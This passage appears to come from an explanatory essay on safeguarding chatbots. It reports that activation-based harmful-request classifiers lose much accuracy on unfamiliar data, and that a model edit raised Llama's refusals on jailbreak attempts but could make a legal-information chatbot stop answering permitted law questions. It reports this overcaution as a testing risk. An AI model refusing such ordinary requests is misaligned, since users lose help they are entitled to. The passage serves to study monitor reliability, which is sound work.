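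The company could move the alarm to an earlier layer, where the model represents harm, but it would also need to test which inputs that alarm works on. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They were more than 98 per cent accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

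If the company edited the model instead, it could make the opposite mistake and assume that the edit affects less than it does. The crime edit by Kasliwal and colleagues also raised Llama's refusals on WildJailbreak, a general set of attempts to get round safety training, from 32.0 to 83.8 per cent. Many companies would welcome that side effect, but one that offers legal information might find that its chatbot had stopped answering questions about the law. Tests on crime requests and plainly harmless ones would not have revealed this, so the company would also need to test legal questions that it wants the chatbot to answer.
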